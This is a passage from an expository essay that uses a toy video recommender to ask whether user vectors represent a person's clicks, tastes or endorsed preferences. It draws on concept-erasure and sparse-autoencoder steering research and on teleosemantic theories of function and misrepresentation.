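Ana's first number corresponds to a single property only because of the axes we chose. If we rotate all the vectors by 45 degrees, Ana's becomes (0.71, 2.12), the outrage clip's becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the documentary's becomes (−0.71, 0.71). Her dot products are still 2 and 1. But if we delete her first number after the rotation, both dot products become 1.5 and both forecasts become 0.82.

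In real systems, no rotation makes every property line up with a single number in the vector. Kozaczuk and colleagues explain that the directions of similar behavioural modes, such as "coffee connoisseur" and "home barista", overlap, and that even unrelated modes have to share directions when there are more modes than numbers. In their invented data, they looked for the single number in the vector, or the single feature of a sparse autoencoder, that best picked out the shoppers with each mode. An average of 28% of the shoppers picked out by the raw numbers had the mode, compared with 53% for the autoencoder's features after near-duplicates were merged. Merging matters because an autoencoder often splits one mode across several features, so switching off one leaves the others in place.

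*Concept erasure* removes one or more whole directions instead of a single number. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes the main methods. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear probe to predict the concept, removes the part of the vectors the probe uses, and repeats until no linear probe succeeds. A later method, LEACE, changes the vectors as little as possible while guaranteeing that no linear classifier can predict the concept from them.

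Erasing a direction can also distort the forecasts for other items whose vectors lie partly along it. When we deleted Ana's first number after the rotation, we removed her position along the direction of the rant against documentary makers, whose original vector is (1, −1). If an engineer wanted to erase only the taste for rants, this deletion would lower Ana's rant forecast from 0.73 to 0.50 as intended, but it would also lower her forecast for ordinary outrage clips from 0.88 to 0.82 and raise her forecast for documentaries from 0.73 to 0.82.

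According to *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), deleting one of two directions leaves the other with 1 − ρ² of its squared length, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. For outrage and rants ρ is 0.71, so deleting one removes about half of the other's squared length. A slanted projection can delete one direction and leave the other unchanged, but it must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). That factor is 1.4 for outrage and rants and about 7 when ρ is 0.99, and a vector seven times its normal length may well be outside the range the decoder can handle.

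Two properties can also overlap in the vector because they are correlated in the world, rather than by accident. Suppose the engineer erases low mood using labels from a questionnaire. People with low mood often watch at three in the morning, so the erasure probably also removes some information about viewing hours. If the forecasts get worse, the service will seem to have been using people's moods, when it may have been using only their viewing hours. This is the most serious way to mistake a model of behaviour for a model of a mind. The engineer should therefore check that a probe for viewing hours still works after the erasure, or repeat the test on groups of users in whom mood and viewing hours are unrelated.

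Erasure can also remove too little. Suppose users in low spirits have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and everyone else has (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No weighted sum can separate the groups, but the product of the two numbers separates them perfectly. LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the problem beyond the linear case as largely open. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that a later part of a system may still infer an erased concept from other information the erasure preserved. The linear guarantee suits the video service's dot product well, but it is a poor fit for a network with several layers after the vector.

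Finally, removing information can make a system better. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) searched for matching summaries of Swiss court cases across languages. Erasing the language of each document from its vector improved the results in every case but one, in which they were already perfect. The language information had clearly been making the search worse. So even if forecasts don't get worse after an ablation, the removed information may have been affecting them.

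### Steering real recommenders

Engineers have started to change the user vectors of working recommendation models, mainly to give people control over what they see. Their experiments come close to Harding's modify intervention.

Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, trained transformers to predict the next film or song from only the sequence of items in a person's history. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of the first layer. In the model they examined most closely, the best single number in that layer had an average correlation of 0.20 with a film's genre across 19 genre labels, while the best autoencoder feature averaged 0.44. To steer the model, they set one feature to a chosen value at the last step of a person's history, rebuilt the layer's output from the altered features and ran the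 rest of the model.

For one user whose recommendations were mostly action films and thrillers, setting the science-fiction feature to +2 added several science-fiction films, and at +5 every film on the list was science fiction. Many of these were still action films or thrillers, so the change kept some of the user's other preferences. For another user, whose whole list was science fiction, setting the feature to 0 removed only some of the films. Removing them all required a value of −2, although the autoencoder itself never produces negative values.

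The second user shows why we should distinguish ablation from modification. Setting the feature to 0 switches it off, but other features may also carry information about science fiction. Setting it to −2 pushes the vector towards an aversion that no real history would produce through that feature. The disappearance of science fiction at −2 therefore doesn't prove that this one feature held the user's taste for it. Concluding that it did would repeat the mistake we made when we set Ana's first number to 0.

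As Klenitskiy and colleagues raised a genre's feature from −10 to +10, the genre's share of the top ten over all test users rose steadily. The side effects mostly made sense. The fantasy feature also brought in adventure films, the children's feature pushed out drama and crime, and the western feature raised only westerns. Recommendation accuracy usually fell by less than 10% for values between −2 and +2, but it could fall a great deal for values below −5 or above +5.

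The researchers treat lost accuracy as a tradeoff for control. On Harding's account, it is also evidence that the vectors were right about people, because pushing accurate vectors away from the truth should make the forecasts worse. However, an unnatural vector would also make forecasts worse, and extreme changes are more likely to produce one, so moderate changes are more informative.

Ordinary linear probes tracked genre much better than the autoencoder did, with an average correlation of 0.7, but steering along the probes' directions worked about as well overall as steering along the autoencoder's. A direction that is better for reading a property is therefore not necessarily better for changing what the system does.

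In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of recommender, which compresses a person's history into one vector and then expands that vector into a score for every item. They placed a sparse autoencoder between the two steps. In one such model, ELSA, rebuilding the vector of 1,024 numbers from only 32 active features kept 95% of the model's success at finding withheld films.

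They labelled the features afterwards with tags that users had given to films. To steer, they scaled a person's features so that they added up to 1, giving a list z, and then mixed in the chosen feature j:

new z = (1 − α) × z + α × (1 for feature j, 0 for the rest).

With α = 0.15, boosting the "David Lynch" feature for a lover of classic Hollywood films added *Mulholland Drive* to the recommendations. Boosting "love story" added both *Titanic* and *Casablanca*, so the steering blended the new theme with the person's existing tastes.

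The result did not carry over to a second recommender, MultVAE. Boosting the feature that most strongly represented each tag failed completely, because the same features came up for many different tags. Choosing the feature most specific to each tag helped somewhat. A description that people find natural, such as "the love story feature", therefore does not guarantee that boosting the feature will change the recommendations to match.

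Spišák and colleagues also came closest to testing a correct intervention. For each person, they found the theme that stood out most in the withheld films compared with the rest of her history, and boosted it. This moves the vector towards a fact about her that it had represented too weakly or not at all. In ELSA, mild boosts brought the recommendations closer to that theme while keeping them relevant. But the researchers used the withheld films both to choose the boost and to judge the recommendations, so the experiment does not independently test whether the vectors had been wrong about anyone.

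Both experiments are good evidence that recommenders use information about which kinds of film a person watches, but they don't show that the vectors represent what people want. The labels describe films, and the researchers judged the recommendations against recorded behaviour without asking users whether they liked the films they were recommended.

### Wrong forecasts and wrong vectors

A forecast can be wrong when the vector is right, and vice versa. Suppose Ben's thumb slips and he opens the rant against documentary makers. The service had forecast a 27% chance of a click, so its loss is 1.9 bits, higher than usual. But his vector, (1, 2), accurately summarized his habits and needs no correction, so the forecast was bad even though the vector didn't misrepresent him.

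The vector may become inaccurate afterwards, though. A training step of size 1 multiplies the clip's vector, (1, −1), by the error, 0.73, and adds the result to Ben's vector, which becomes (1.73, 1.27). The service now forecasts that he will click 85% of outrage clips and 78% of documentaries, which is the wrong order. Real systems take much smaller steps and average over many events, so one slip would rarely do this much harm.

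When two people share an account, its vector can forecast clicks accurately and still misrepresent one of them. Ana's brother clicks outrage clips 95% of the time when he watches, and a first number of 3 predicts that rate. Resetting the number to 2 would improve the forecasts on Ana's evenings but worsen them on his, raising the average loss there from 0.28 to 0.32 bits. On his evenings, the vector misrepresents Ana but not the person using the account. Before changing the vector to correct it, the engineer has to decide whether the service is meant to forecast Ana or whoever is using the account.

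A stale profile was once correct. Suppose Ana loses interest in outrage clips over the summer and now clicks them half the time, while the service still uses (2, 1). Its average loss on those clips is 1.63 bits, and correcting the first number to 0 would reduce the loss to 1 bit. Kozaczuk and colleagues worked with fixed snapshots of users and note that people's modes change, perhaps because their preferences or circumstances have. A single snapshot can't show such a change, so an engineer would need to compare vectors from different dates or date each claim about the user.

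Harding notes that theorists disagree about cases like this. A vector can be wrong because the encoder malfunctioned, or because the encoder worked properly but the environment had changed. On some versions of teleosemantics, only the malfunction counts as misrepresentation. Ana's encoder worked properly on the data it had, so those theorists might say that her stale vector is inaccurate through bad luck but doesn't misrepresent her. An engineer can set this dispute aside when deciding whether to refresh the vector, because the correction improves the forecasts either way. But the permanent fix depends on the cause. A stale profile needs more frequent updates, and a shared account needs separate profiles.

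### Errors by the network's own standard

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between two writers called John and Steve, raises a deeper objection. It discusses an image classifier that labels a raccoon as a cat. We call this a mistake because *we* want the classifier to pick out cats. Similarly, a language model that produces a false sentence may be predicting the next word very well, which is what its training rewarded. Steve suggests that, by its own standard, the model isn't misrepresenting anything. A video service that has minimised its loss on clicks could be defended in the same way.

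John's reply appeals to function, as teleosemantic theories do. If training optimised some inner state to respond to horses, that state would still be wrong when it responded to a cow at night. John doesn't commit to this account of function, but he thinks it at least addresses the problem of error, which correlation can't do.

A commenter on the dialogue rejects the appeal to function because we can be right or wrong about things that made no difference to our ancestors' survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet. The commenter looks at predictions instead. On this view, if someone sees a cow at night and expects a torch to reveal a horse, she is objectively wrong when it reveals a cow. If she expected an even chance of either animal, her state meant something like "horse or cow at night" and was correct.

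For clicks, either reply is enough. Training minimises the total loss over all users, and a network can reach that minimum and still be wrong about some of them. After the brother's month, the service's loss on Ana is 0.59 bits per outrage clip when it could be 0.53, so it is mistaken by the measure used to train it. The estimate can be false even if it was the best anyone could make from the log.

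The objection is much stronger when applied to what Ana would rather be shown. On the commenter's view, we need to find a prediction that fails because the vector ranks outrage above documentaries. But the service predicts only clicks, and those predictions are accurate. If it also used her vector to choose a gift subscription, and she sent back a year of outrage clips, its prediction about what she wanted would have failed. Without such a use, the claim that the vector is wrong about her wishes has to rest on the vector's function, which depends on what training selected it to do.

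## What training selected the vector to do

A function sets a standard that a thing can fail to meet. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joe's pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin after damage has left it unable to, so we can call the gland faulty and not merely different. This standard is descriptive and doesn't prescribe what the gland ought to do. Teleosemantic theories explain misrepresentation in the same way. Whether Ana's vector is failing therefore depends on whether its function is to match her wishes or only her clicks.

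### Functions from selection and learning

Most of these theories rely on a historical account, in which a thing's function is what earlier things of its type did that explains why the type still exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive, so only pumping is their function. Some philosophers count only recent selection, because functions can lapse. For example, penguins' flippers evolved from wings that were selected for flight, but the flippers aren't for flying.

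Natural selection can't give Ana's vector a function, because the vector leaves no offspring. But the philosopher Ruth Millikan allows functions that come from selection among habits and ideas, David Papineau appeals to learning, and Fred Dretske appeals to conditioning. Justin Garson argues that a process can create functions by retaining one thing rather than another, even if neither copies itself, as when some connections in the brain last and others disappear. Millikan adds that a new item can derive its function from the mechanism that produced it. We need this idea for systems that compute a new vector each time Ana opens the app, because those exact values may never have existed before.

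### The frog's mistake

A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. Suppose it strikes at a passing pellet. The signal in its brain can be wrong about the pellet if evolution gave the signal a function that concerns flies, but not if the signal represents whatever causes it. The main versions of teleosemantics disagree about what the signal's function is.

Millikan's account depends largely on how the frog uses the signal. She holds that a representation stands between a producer and a consumer that evolution or learning has shaped to work together. Here the visual system produces the signal, and the mechanism that moves the tongue consumes it. The consumer's function is to get food into the frog. For it to have done this in the usual way in the past, the signal had to correspond to food at the place it indicated. The content is therefore "frog food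 here, now", and the pellet makes the signal false. The frog also needed oxygen, but oxygen was there whether or not the signal occurred, so the content need not include it.

On Karen Neander's producer-based theory, a sensory system has the function of responding to certain causes by going into certain states, and these states represent those causes. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It can't respond to nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected it for doing so. The signal means "small, dark, moving thing", which is true of the pellet. The signal can still be wrong, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

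Nicholas Shea doesn't require a clean division between producer and consumer. He looks for outcomes that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to different kinds of input and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this requirement, whereas one that also responds to light just about meets it. Something must also have stabilised the outcome, such as natural selection, learning, or its contribution to the system's own survival. Shea calls an outcome that meets both conditions a task function. The system's inner states get their content from the relations to the world, such as correlations, that help explain how it achieves the outcome.

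### What happens when Ana ignores a clip

To apply these theories to Ana, we need to know what training does to her vector. Earlier examples used a rule that multiplies the forecast error by the clip's vector. This rule follows from the log loss, which training is designed to minimize.

Let u be Ana's vector, v the clip's vector and x their dot product. The forecast p is the logistic function of x. The outcome y is 1 if she clicks and 0 if she doesn't. For one showing, the loss is

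L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

The natural logarithm keeps the derivation tidy. Measuring the loss in bits would only multiply everything by a constant.

We want to know how the loss changes when u changes, and we can find out in steps. As p changes, the loss changes at the rate (p − y)/(p(1 − p)). As x changes, p changes at the rate p(1 − p). When we multiply these rates, p(1 − p) cancels, which leaves p − y. Finally, x changes with each number in u at a rate equal to the corresponding number in v. The gradient of the loss is therefore (p − y)v, and training moves the vector a small distance in the opposite direction:

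Δu = −η(p − y)v,

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Suppose the service shows Ana the outrage clip and she ignores it. The forecast was 0.881, the outcome is 0 and the clip's vector is (1, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, her vector changes by −0.1 × 0.881 × (1, 0) = (−0.088, 0). It moves from (2, 1) to (1.912, 1), and the forecast for the clip falls from 0.881 to 0.871. The documentary number stays the same because the clip's vector has a 0 in that position.

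If she had clicked, her first number would have risen by only 0.1 × (1 − 0.881) = 0.012. One ignored clip lowers the number about as much as seven clicks raise it. But Ana clicks this clip about seven times for every time she ignores it, so the upward and downward steps cancel out on average, and her first number stays close to 2. If it started at 1.5, it would rise on average until it reached about 2.

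Training set the vector's first number to 2, rather than 1 or 3, because at 2 the forecasts match how often she clicks. The dot product explains why a first number of 2 gives a forecast of 0.88, but not why the number is 2.

Suppose another user clicks exactly as Ana does but really wants outrage clips. If both start with the same vector and see the same clips, every training step is identical and they end with the same vector, so their different wishes had no effect on it. No clip uses the late-night number, so its change at each step is always −η(p − y) × 0 = 0. Training to predict clicks neither set nor maintained that number, so on a historical theory it has no function in the video service. It could get one if the company also trained the network to choose when to send Ana notifications.

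Some features of a trained vector don't help with forecasting. The penalty on large numbers pulls Ana's first number towards zero after every showing. If that pull is 0.01 times the number, on the same scale as the error, the first number settles at about 1.84 and the forecast at 0.86, slightly below her true rate of 0.88. The penalty is included because the vectors of users with short histories would otherwise follow a few chance clicks. As a result, Ana's vector is slightly inaccurate by the standard of its own function, and more training won't correct it.

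### Whether gradient descent selects

One could reasonably doubt that training is a form of selection. Natural selection works on a population of variants, some of which leave more copies than others, but the service holds only one row of numbers for Ana. The service also calculates which change to make to that row, whereas mutations occur without regard to whether they would help.

To see how much these differences matter, suppose the service learned by trial and error. After Ana ignores the clip, her current first number, 2, has a loss of 2.13. The service tries 2.1, which has a loss of 2.22, and then 1.9, which has a loss of 2.04. It keeps 1.9 and discards the other two, which is selection among three candidates. Between 1.9 and 2.1 the loss rises by 0.176 over a distance of 0.2, a slope of 0.88. That slope is p − y, which we derived above, so computing the gradient gives the same comparison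 without the trials.

A function is supposed to explain why Ana's number is 2, and it is 2 because numbers near 2 produce accurate forecasts for her. Her number changes when the forecasts are wrong and persists when they are right, as Garson's looser notion and Shea's stabilisation by learning require. A critic can correctly point out that nothing eliminated the candidates the service never tried, since they never existed, but this doesn't affect the explanation. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) rejects the teleosemantic case for language models but accepts that gradient descent involves genuine selection.

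Selection alone doesn't make a state a representation. Ramsey objected that a gun's firing pin has a function too, yet nobody would call it a representation. The case for Ana's vector also depends on the service using it as a stand-in for her when it scores clips she has never seen. Selection adds a standard by which that stand-in can be wrong.

### Producer and consumer in a recommender

When the service stores a row for each user, the producer of Ana's vector is the training step that updates her row. The consumer is the part that multiplies her vector by clip vectors and ranks the results. Millikan requires producer and consumer to be adapted to each other, and joint training adapts them because the clip vectors also change when Ana ignores a clip. By the same derivation, the outrage clip's vector would move by −0.1 × 0.881 × (2, 1), from (1, 0) to (0.82, −0.09). A number in Ana's row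 therefore has meaning only in relation to the clip vectors trained with it.

In a transformer, training adjusts the weights of a network that computes vectors for all users, so it shapes Ana's vector only indirectly. The network is the producer, and its function is to make vectors that lead to accurate forecasts. When Ana opens the app, the network computes a new vector for her, and that vector gets its function from the network in the way Millikan describes for new items.

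| System | Producer | Consumer | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's stored vector (2, 1) | The training step that rewrites her row | The dot product, the logistic function and the ranking | Accurate click forecasts |
| Yandex's advertising model | The networks that condense a user's history | The dot product with each ad's vector | Accurate forecasts of clicks on ads |
| A policy network that runs Ana's feed | The layers that update the hidden state | The layers that assign a probability to each clip | Minutes watched |

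The policy network fits this scheme least well, because the same layers may both update the hidden state and use it. Shea's version has an advantage here because it requires only a stabilised outcome and inner states that help explain that outcome.

The theories differ over the month when Ana's brother borrowed her account and her vector rose to (3, 1). On Millikan's view, the vector is supposed to match whatever it had to match for scoring to succeed in the past, which was the click tendencies of whoever was about to see the clip. When Ana comes back, it doesn't match hers, so it misrepresents her. On a producer-based view like Neander's, the vector responded as it should to the clicks on the account, so it may be accurate about those clicks and only out of date as a guide to Ana. A bug that recorded scrolling as clicking would make the vector false on either view.

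None of these verdicts refers to what Ana wanted. So far, the only standard that training has given her vector concerns clicks.

### From word vectors to user vectors

Fintan Mallory has applied Millikan's framework to word embeddings, which are closely related to user vectors. A word embedding is a list of numbers that a network learns for each word. According to Umeå University's announcement of a talk on the subject, the test case is Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov published in 2013. Word2Vec learns its vectors by predicting which words occur near one another. In one common version, it takes the dot product of two words' vectors and passes it through the logistic function to predict whether the words occurred together. Its training step is the one we derived for Ana, with a word in place of the user and a neighbouring word in place of the clip.

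Mallory argues in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* that the descriptive content of a word's vector consists of facts about the contexts in which the word appears. The vector for "cat" would thus describe the text around "cat" rather than cats themselves. He also treats embeddings as what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe how things are and direct what happens next. For example, a beaver's tail splash reports danger and makes other beavers dive.

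Both ideas apply easily to Ana. Her contexts are the clips she clicked or ignored, so her vector would describe which clips she clicks. Her first number would also have a directive side, because a value of 2 moves outrage clips up her feed. The description may be accurate even if the directive leads to a feed she dislikes. An engineer who accepts this reading can therefore criticize how the service uses Ana's vector without claiming that the vector is false.

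Mallory also distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. This helps with the problem that rotating a user vector's axes changes every number in the vector but leaves the forecasts the same. After a rotation, the whole vector can keep its content even though its first number no longer corresponds to outrage.

The analogy with words is weaker in one respect. It is at least plausible that much of a word's meaning lies in how people use it, so a description of its contexts may come close to a description of its meaning. What Ana wants isn't made up of the clips she appears alongside. Even if a preference is just a disposition to choose, clicking is only one of the dispositions that matter. Mallory's analysis, applied to people, gives better support to the claim that their vectors represent behaviour. (He also argues that relations between the vectors mirror relations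 between their contents, which is a matter of geometry.)

### Can a function reach beyond the data?

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the states of a language model could be about the world even though the model learned only from text. The published version (2026) requires that the states stand in suitable causal and informational relations to things in the world, and that a history of selection has given them the function of carrying that information.

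They argue that a language model can meet the causal condition because people who live in the world wrote its training text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because other people told us about it. Text links a language model to uranium in the same indirect way. The causal chain to Ana's vector is much shorter, because her wishes influence her clicks and her clicks change her vector, with no other speaker in between. If her wishes left some trace in the log, the vector can meet the causal condition for them.

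The selection condition is harder to meet. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), the difficulty is whether a function learned from text can be directed at things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer by separating a model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. A language model's proximate function is to predict the next piece of text. An ultimate function is a broader goal it achieves by doing so, such as describing real events accurately. For the video service, the proximate function is to forecast clicks, and a possible ultimate function is to find what people want to watch.

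They give two arguments for ultimate functions that concern the world. The more cautious one relies only on prediction. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in records of the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its internal states that represented whether a square held "my" piece, "your" piece or no piece. When the researchers changed a piece from "yours" to "mine" along these directions, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

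Economy also explains why the video service compresses Ana's responses to ten thousand clips into two numbers. But by this argument, training favours states that track whatever generated the data. In Othello, the board and the rules determine which moves are legal, so tracking the board helps a network predict them. Ana's clicks depend on provocation, habit and a clip's place on the screen as well as on what she wants, and a vector that mixes all of these may forecast her clicks better than one that isolates her wishes. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat games as special because their rules are so clear. In a later summary, they also raise the possibility that a model's states have "alien" contents that don't line up with human concepts. The first number in a user vector could track something like "clips that are hard to scroll past", which is neither a taste nor a single behaviour that anyone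 had a name for.

Their stronger argument concerns fine-tuning, the further training of a model after it has learned to predict text. Suppose judges choose the answer with fewer falsehoods from each pair, and training makes the chosen answers more likely. Then training keeps the inner states that help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. The model may still make mistakes, but the argument rests on the standard used for selection, which went beyond the text.

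The service asks Ana which clip she would rather be shown, and she picks the documentary. A common way to train on such comparisons is to pass the difference between the two scores through the logistic function. The documentary scores 1 and the outrage clip 2, so the forecast that she will pick the documentary is the logistic function of −1, or about 0.27. The difference between the clips' vectors is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the same derivation gives a change of −0.1 × (0.27 − 1) × (−1, 1), or about (−0.073, 0.073), and her vector becomes (1.927, 1.073).

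After eight such answers, her vector is about (1.50, 1.50), which puts the documentary just ahead. The forecast click probability is now about 0.82 for both clips, although she still clicks 88% of outrage clips and 73% of documentaries. The vector now predicts her stated wishes better but her clicks worse. If the service also keeps training the same two numbers on clicks, they will end up between the values that fit her clicks and those that fit her answers. It would be safer to use separate numbers for predicting her clicks and for representing her stated wishes.

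A company can also select for what users want without asking them. Its engineers might run two versions of the service for a month and keep the one with the higher renewal rate. If people renew when they get what they want, this selection gives the whole system an ultimate function that concerns what users want. But choosing between two systems hardly constrains any one user's vector. The values in Ana's vector would still come from thousands of clicks, so I would not infer from a successful live test that her vector has the function of tracking what she wants.

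### When fine-tuning points at beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, uses teleosemantics to argue that before fine-tuning, language models' inner vectors represent statistics about which words occur together. In its view, fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their labels for outputs, rather than towards the world itself. For example, judges reward an answer about uranium when it matches what they believe about uranium.

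The first half of this argument applies to user vectors with little change. Vectors trained on clicks would represent which people and clips occur together. This agrees with Mallory's reading and with the balance of upward and downward steps in Ana's first number.

Someone who hoped that a language model represents uranium would be disappointed to learn that it represents beliefs about uranium. The same finding is less disappointing for a user's vector, because beliefs are part of the user's mind. If fine-tuning on Ana's answers directs her vector towards her beliefs about what she wants, the vector still represents something in her mind, even if those beliefs are wrong. For example, she may think she likes documentaries but be bored by every one she starts.

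It matters whose beliefs the training uses. Suppose the company pays reviewers to look at each user's history and mark which clips would suit that person. Fine-tuning on their labels would push Ana's vector towards the reviewers' beliefs about her. If they all assume that people enjoy the outrage clips they click, and Ana doesn't, the vector would misrepresent her wishes because the reviewers misjudged them. Even when the labels come from Ana herself, there is reason to say that her vector represents her beliefs only in so far as her answers express them.

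The paper also claims that a system can be competent in matters about the world without having states directed at the world, at least in the case of understanding. By analogy, a service could give Ana a feed she is happy with by forecasting her answers, whatever we decide about the contents of its vectors. Her happiness with it wouldn't prove that the service represents her wishes.

### Vectors without a history

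A theory that derives content from history implies that anything without such a history has no content. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a chance collision of particles in a swamp that produces an exact copy of him. The copy, called Swampman, talks and behaves as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But neither evolution nor learning shaped Swampman, so the standard teleosemantic theories imply that his brain states have no functions and are about nothing, which many people find hard to accept.

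The same thing can happen to a user vector. Suppose a disk fault overwrites Ana's row with random numbers that happen to match the old ones, 2 and 1. The service makes the same forecasts as before, with the same accuracy, but on a historical theory the new row doesn't represent anything.

Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition about Swampman is mistaken. In 1700 people could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but they were not imagining a real possibility. Likewise, a Swampman with thoughts may be conceivable but impossible, if having thoughts requires the right past. Biology already has categories that depend on history, since nothing can be your offspring merely by resembling you. Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics is a theory of what thoughts are in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman can't refute it. Critics answer that this gives up on trying to say what thoughts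 fundamentally are.

The swamp case is less troubling for a recommender than in Davidson's original. Much of its force comes from the idea that Swampman would be conscious, and few people think a row of numbers is conscious. The row also doesn't lack a history for long. Each time Ana clicks or ignores a clip, training adjusts the row, and the updates soon balance at 2 because that value predicts her clicks. From then on, the row persists for the same reason the old one did. An engineer should still be careful with a vector that has just received its starting values, since any early success is luck.

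Copied weights, unlike Swampman, have a training history, even on a machine that never trained them. If the company copies Ana's row to a second data centre, the copy contains (2, 1) because the original did, and the original contained it because of her clicks. Copying passes on this history but doesn't create a new function. Suppose a bank buys the vectors and refuses loans to anyone with a high first number. The bank uses the vectors as though they represented unreliability with money, but no training has selected them for that. If the bank then trained the vectors on repayments, they would acquire a new function and lose the old one, as the penguin's flippers did.

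Some philosophers avoid the Swampman problem by removing history from the account of function or reducing its role. Bence Nanay holds, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. Gualtiero Piccinini ties functions to regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival and helping relatives. On his account, functions still depend on the past, but much less.

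Neither theory was designed for recommenders, and a recommender has no obvious fitness. If we substitute the company's success, Nanay's approach assigns too many functions. It would help the company if Ana's vector carried information about what she wants, when she will cancel and how much she earns. On this approach, the vector would have the function of indicating all three and would be failing at most of them, although nobody trained it to indicate any of them. A historical theory has the advantage of limiting a vector's functions to effects that actually shaped it.

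### Functions from what people use a system for

A 2026 conference paper, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, proposes that an AI system's functions depend on the purposes of the people who design, deploy and use it, rather than on its training history. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its deployment function, even if its training only rewarded predicting text. A part's deployment function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's purpose, even if the engineers don't know what that is. For example, Roman builders wanted concrete that would survive seawater, and theirs did because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. On this account, forming the plates is the minerals' function, although the builders didn't know about the plates.

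The account allows for error, because a part that doesn't make its contribution is malfunctioning. The paper also argues that the account suits people who study the insides of networks better than a historical theory does, because they usually want to know how a part helps with the task they use the system for now, which may differ from the training objective.

This account is an attractive way to explain Ana's complaint. If the company deploys its service to show people what they want to watch, her vector is meant to contribute to that purpose and fails to do so in her case. But the account doesn't by itself tell us the vector's own function. For Ben and most other users, clicks and wishes coincide, so the vector helps the service by tracking both. If its function is to track wishes, it misrepresents Ana, but if its function is to track clicks, it is working correctly and the design of the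 service is at fault. Historical theories also have trouble choosing between correlated candidate functions.

Appealing to intentions also raises problems. On this account, if the company announced that it now deploys the service to support its users' wellbeing, the system's function would change, and perhaps the content of every vector too, even though the numbers in the vectors stayed the same. Different people can also use the same system for different purposes. Ana uses the service to find documentaries, while an advertiser uses it to find people who are easily provoked.

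This account also couldn't serve as a theory of human minds, because it explains contents by appeal to intentions, which already have content. That is no objection to using it for artefacts. The two accounts seem useful for different jobs. What people use a system for gives a reasonable standard for judging whether it is good enough, and training history explains what its vectors are sensitive to. A new purpose can give us grounds to complain that the service ignores Ana's wishes, but it doesn't add information about her wishes to the vector (2, 1).

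### Borrowed grounding

Cojocariu grants that training selects, and asks by what standard. An animal's perceptions have to match the world because an animal that gets things wrong may starve, so its states are selected by the same world they represent. A language model's training, by contrast, rewards appropriate text. Even when human judges penalise false answers, the judges are the ones in contact with the world, and the model receives only their verdicts on its sentences. Cojocariu therefore considers the model's grounding borrowed.

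He also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. Fires are among the distant causes of a language model's states, because people who had seen fires wrote about them. But the states don't change when a fire starts or goes out. If settlers took a language model to Mars, "outside" would soon mean a lethal vacuum to them, but the model would keep suggesting a step outside for fresh air until someone trained it on what the settlers had written.

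User vectors do better than language models on coupling. If Ana loses interest in outrage clips and starts clicking them only half the time, her vector will change too. At a learning rate of 0.1, her first number falls from 2 to 1 in about 33 showings, on average, which lowers the forecast from 0.88 to 0.73. The delay is longer if a service updates its vectors only once a week, but the vector still responds to Ana and not just to old descriptions of people like her. However, this coupling is to her clicks. If she came to dislike outrage clips but kept clicking them at the same rate, her vector would not reflect the change, and in that respect it would resemble the language model on Mars.

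The charge of borrowing is also much weaker against a vector trained on the person's own answers than against one trained on reviewers' guesses about her. A language model is connected to fire through a judge who has beliefs about fire. When the service trains Ana's vector on her own survey answers, the judge is Ana, and the vector is meant to represent what she wants. The vector still depends on her for its standard of correctness, but hers is also the mind it is meant to represent.

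Cojocariu would probably not accept this as enough, because he thinks teleosemantics works only for organisms that are already in contact with the world and whose survival depends on getting it right. A user vector does not meet these conditions. But if we require them, no user vector could represent anything about anyone, whether a company trained it on clicks, careful interviews or random numbers. An engineer needs a theory that separates these cases. We can separate them by asking, as Cojocariu does, what training selects against. In the current service, it selects against wrong click forecasts.

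## Deciding between clicks, tastes and endorsed preferences

Even if training selects only against wrong click forecasts, Ana's vector could be about her click tendency, her taste or her endorsed preference. Her click tendency is how often she clicks each kind of clip on the service's current screen. Her taste is how strongly each kind attracts her, whatever screen it appears on. Her endorsed preference is what she would choose to see if she thought about it. Outrage clips do attract Ana, so her taste roughly agrees with her clicks, but her endorsed preference, judging by the survey, puts documentaries first.

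User vectors correlate with click tendencies, tastes and endorsed preferences. The correlation is usually strongest for click tendencies, because training fits the vectors to clicks. It is weaker for tastes, since habit and screen layout also affect clicks, and weaker still for endorsed preferences. But if we decided what a vector represents by picking its strongest correlation, we would always pick the click log over anything about the user.

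### How clicks and endorsed preferences come apart

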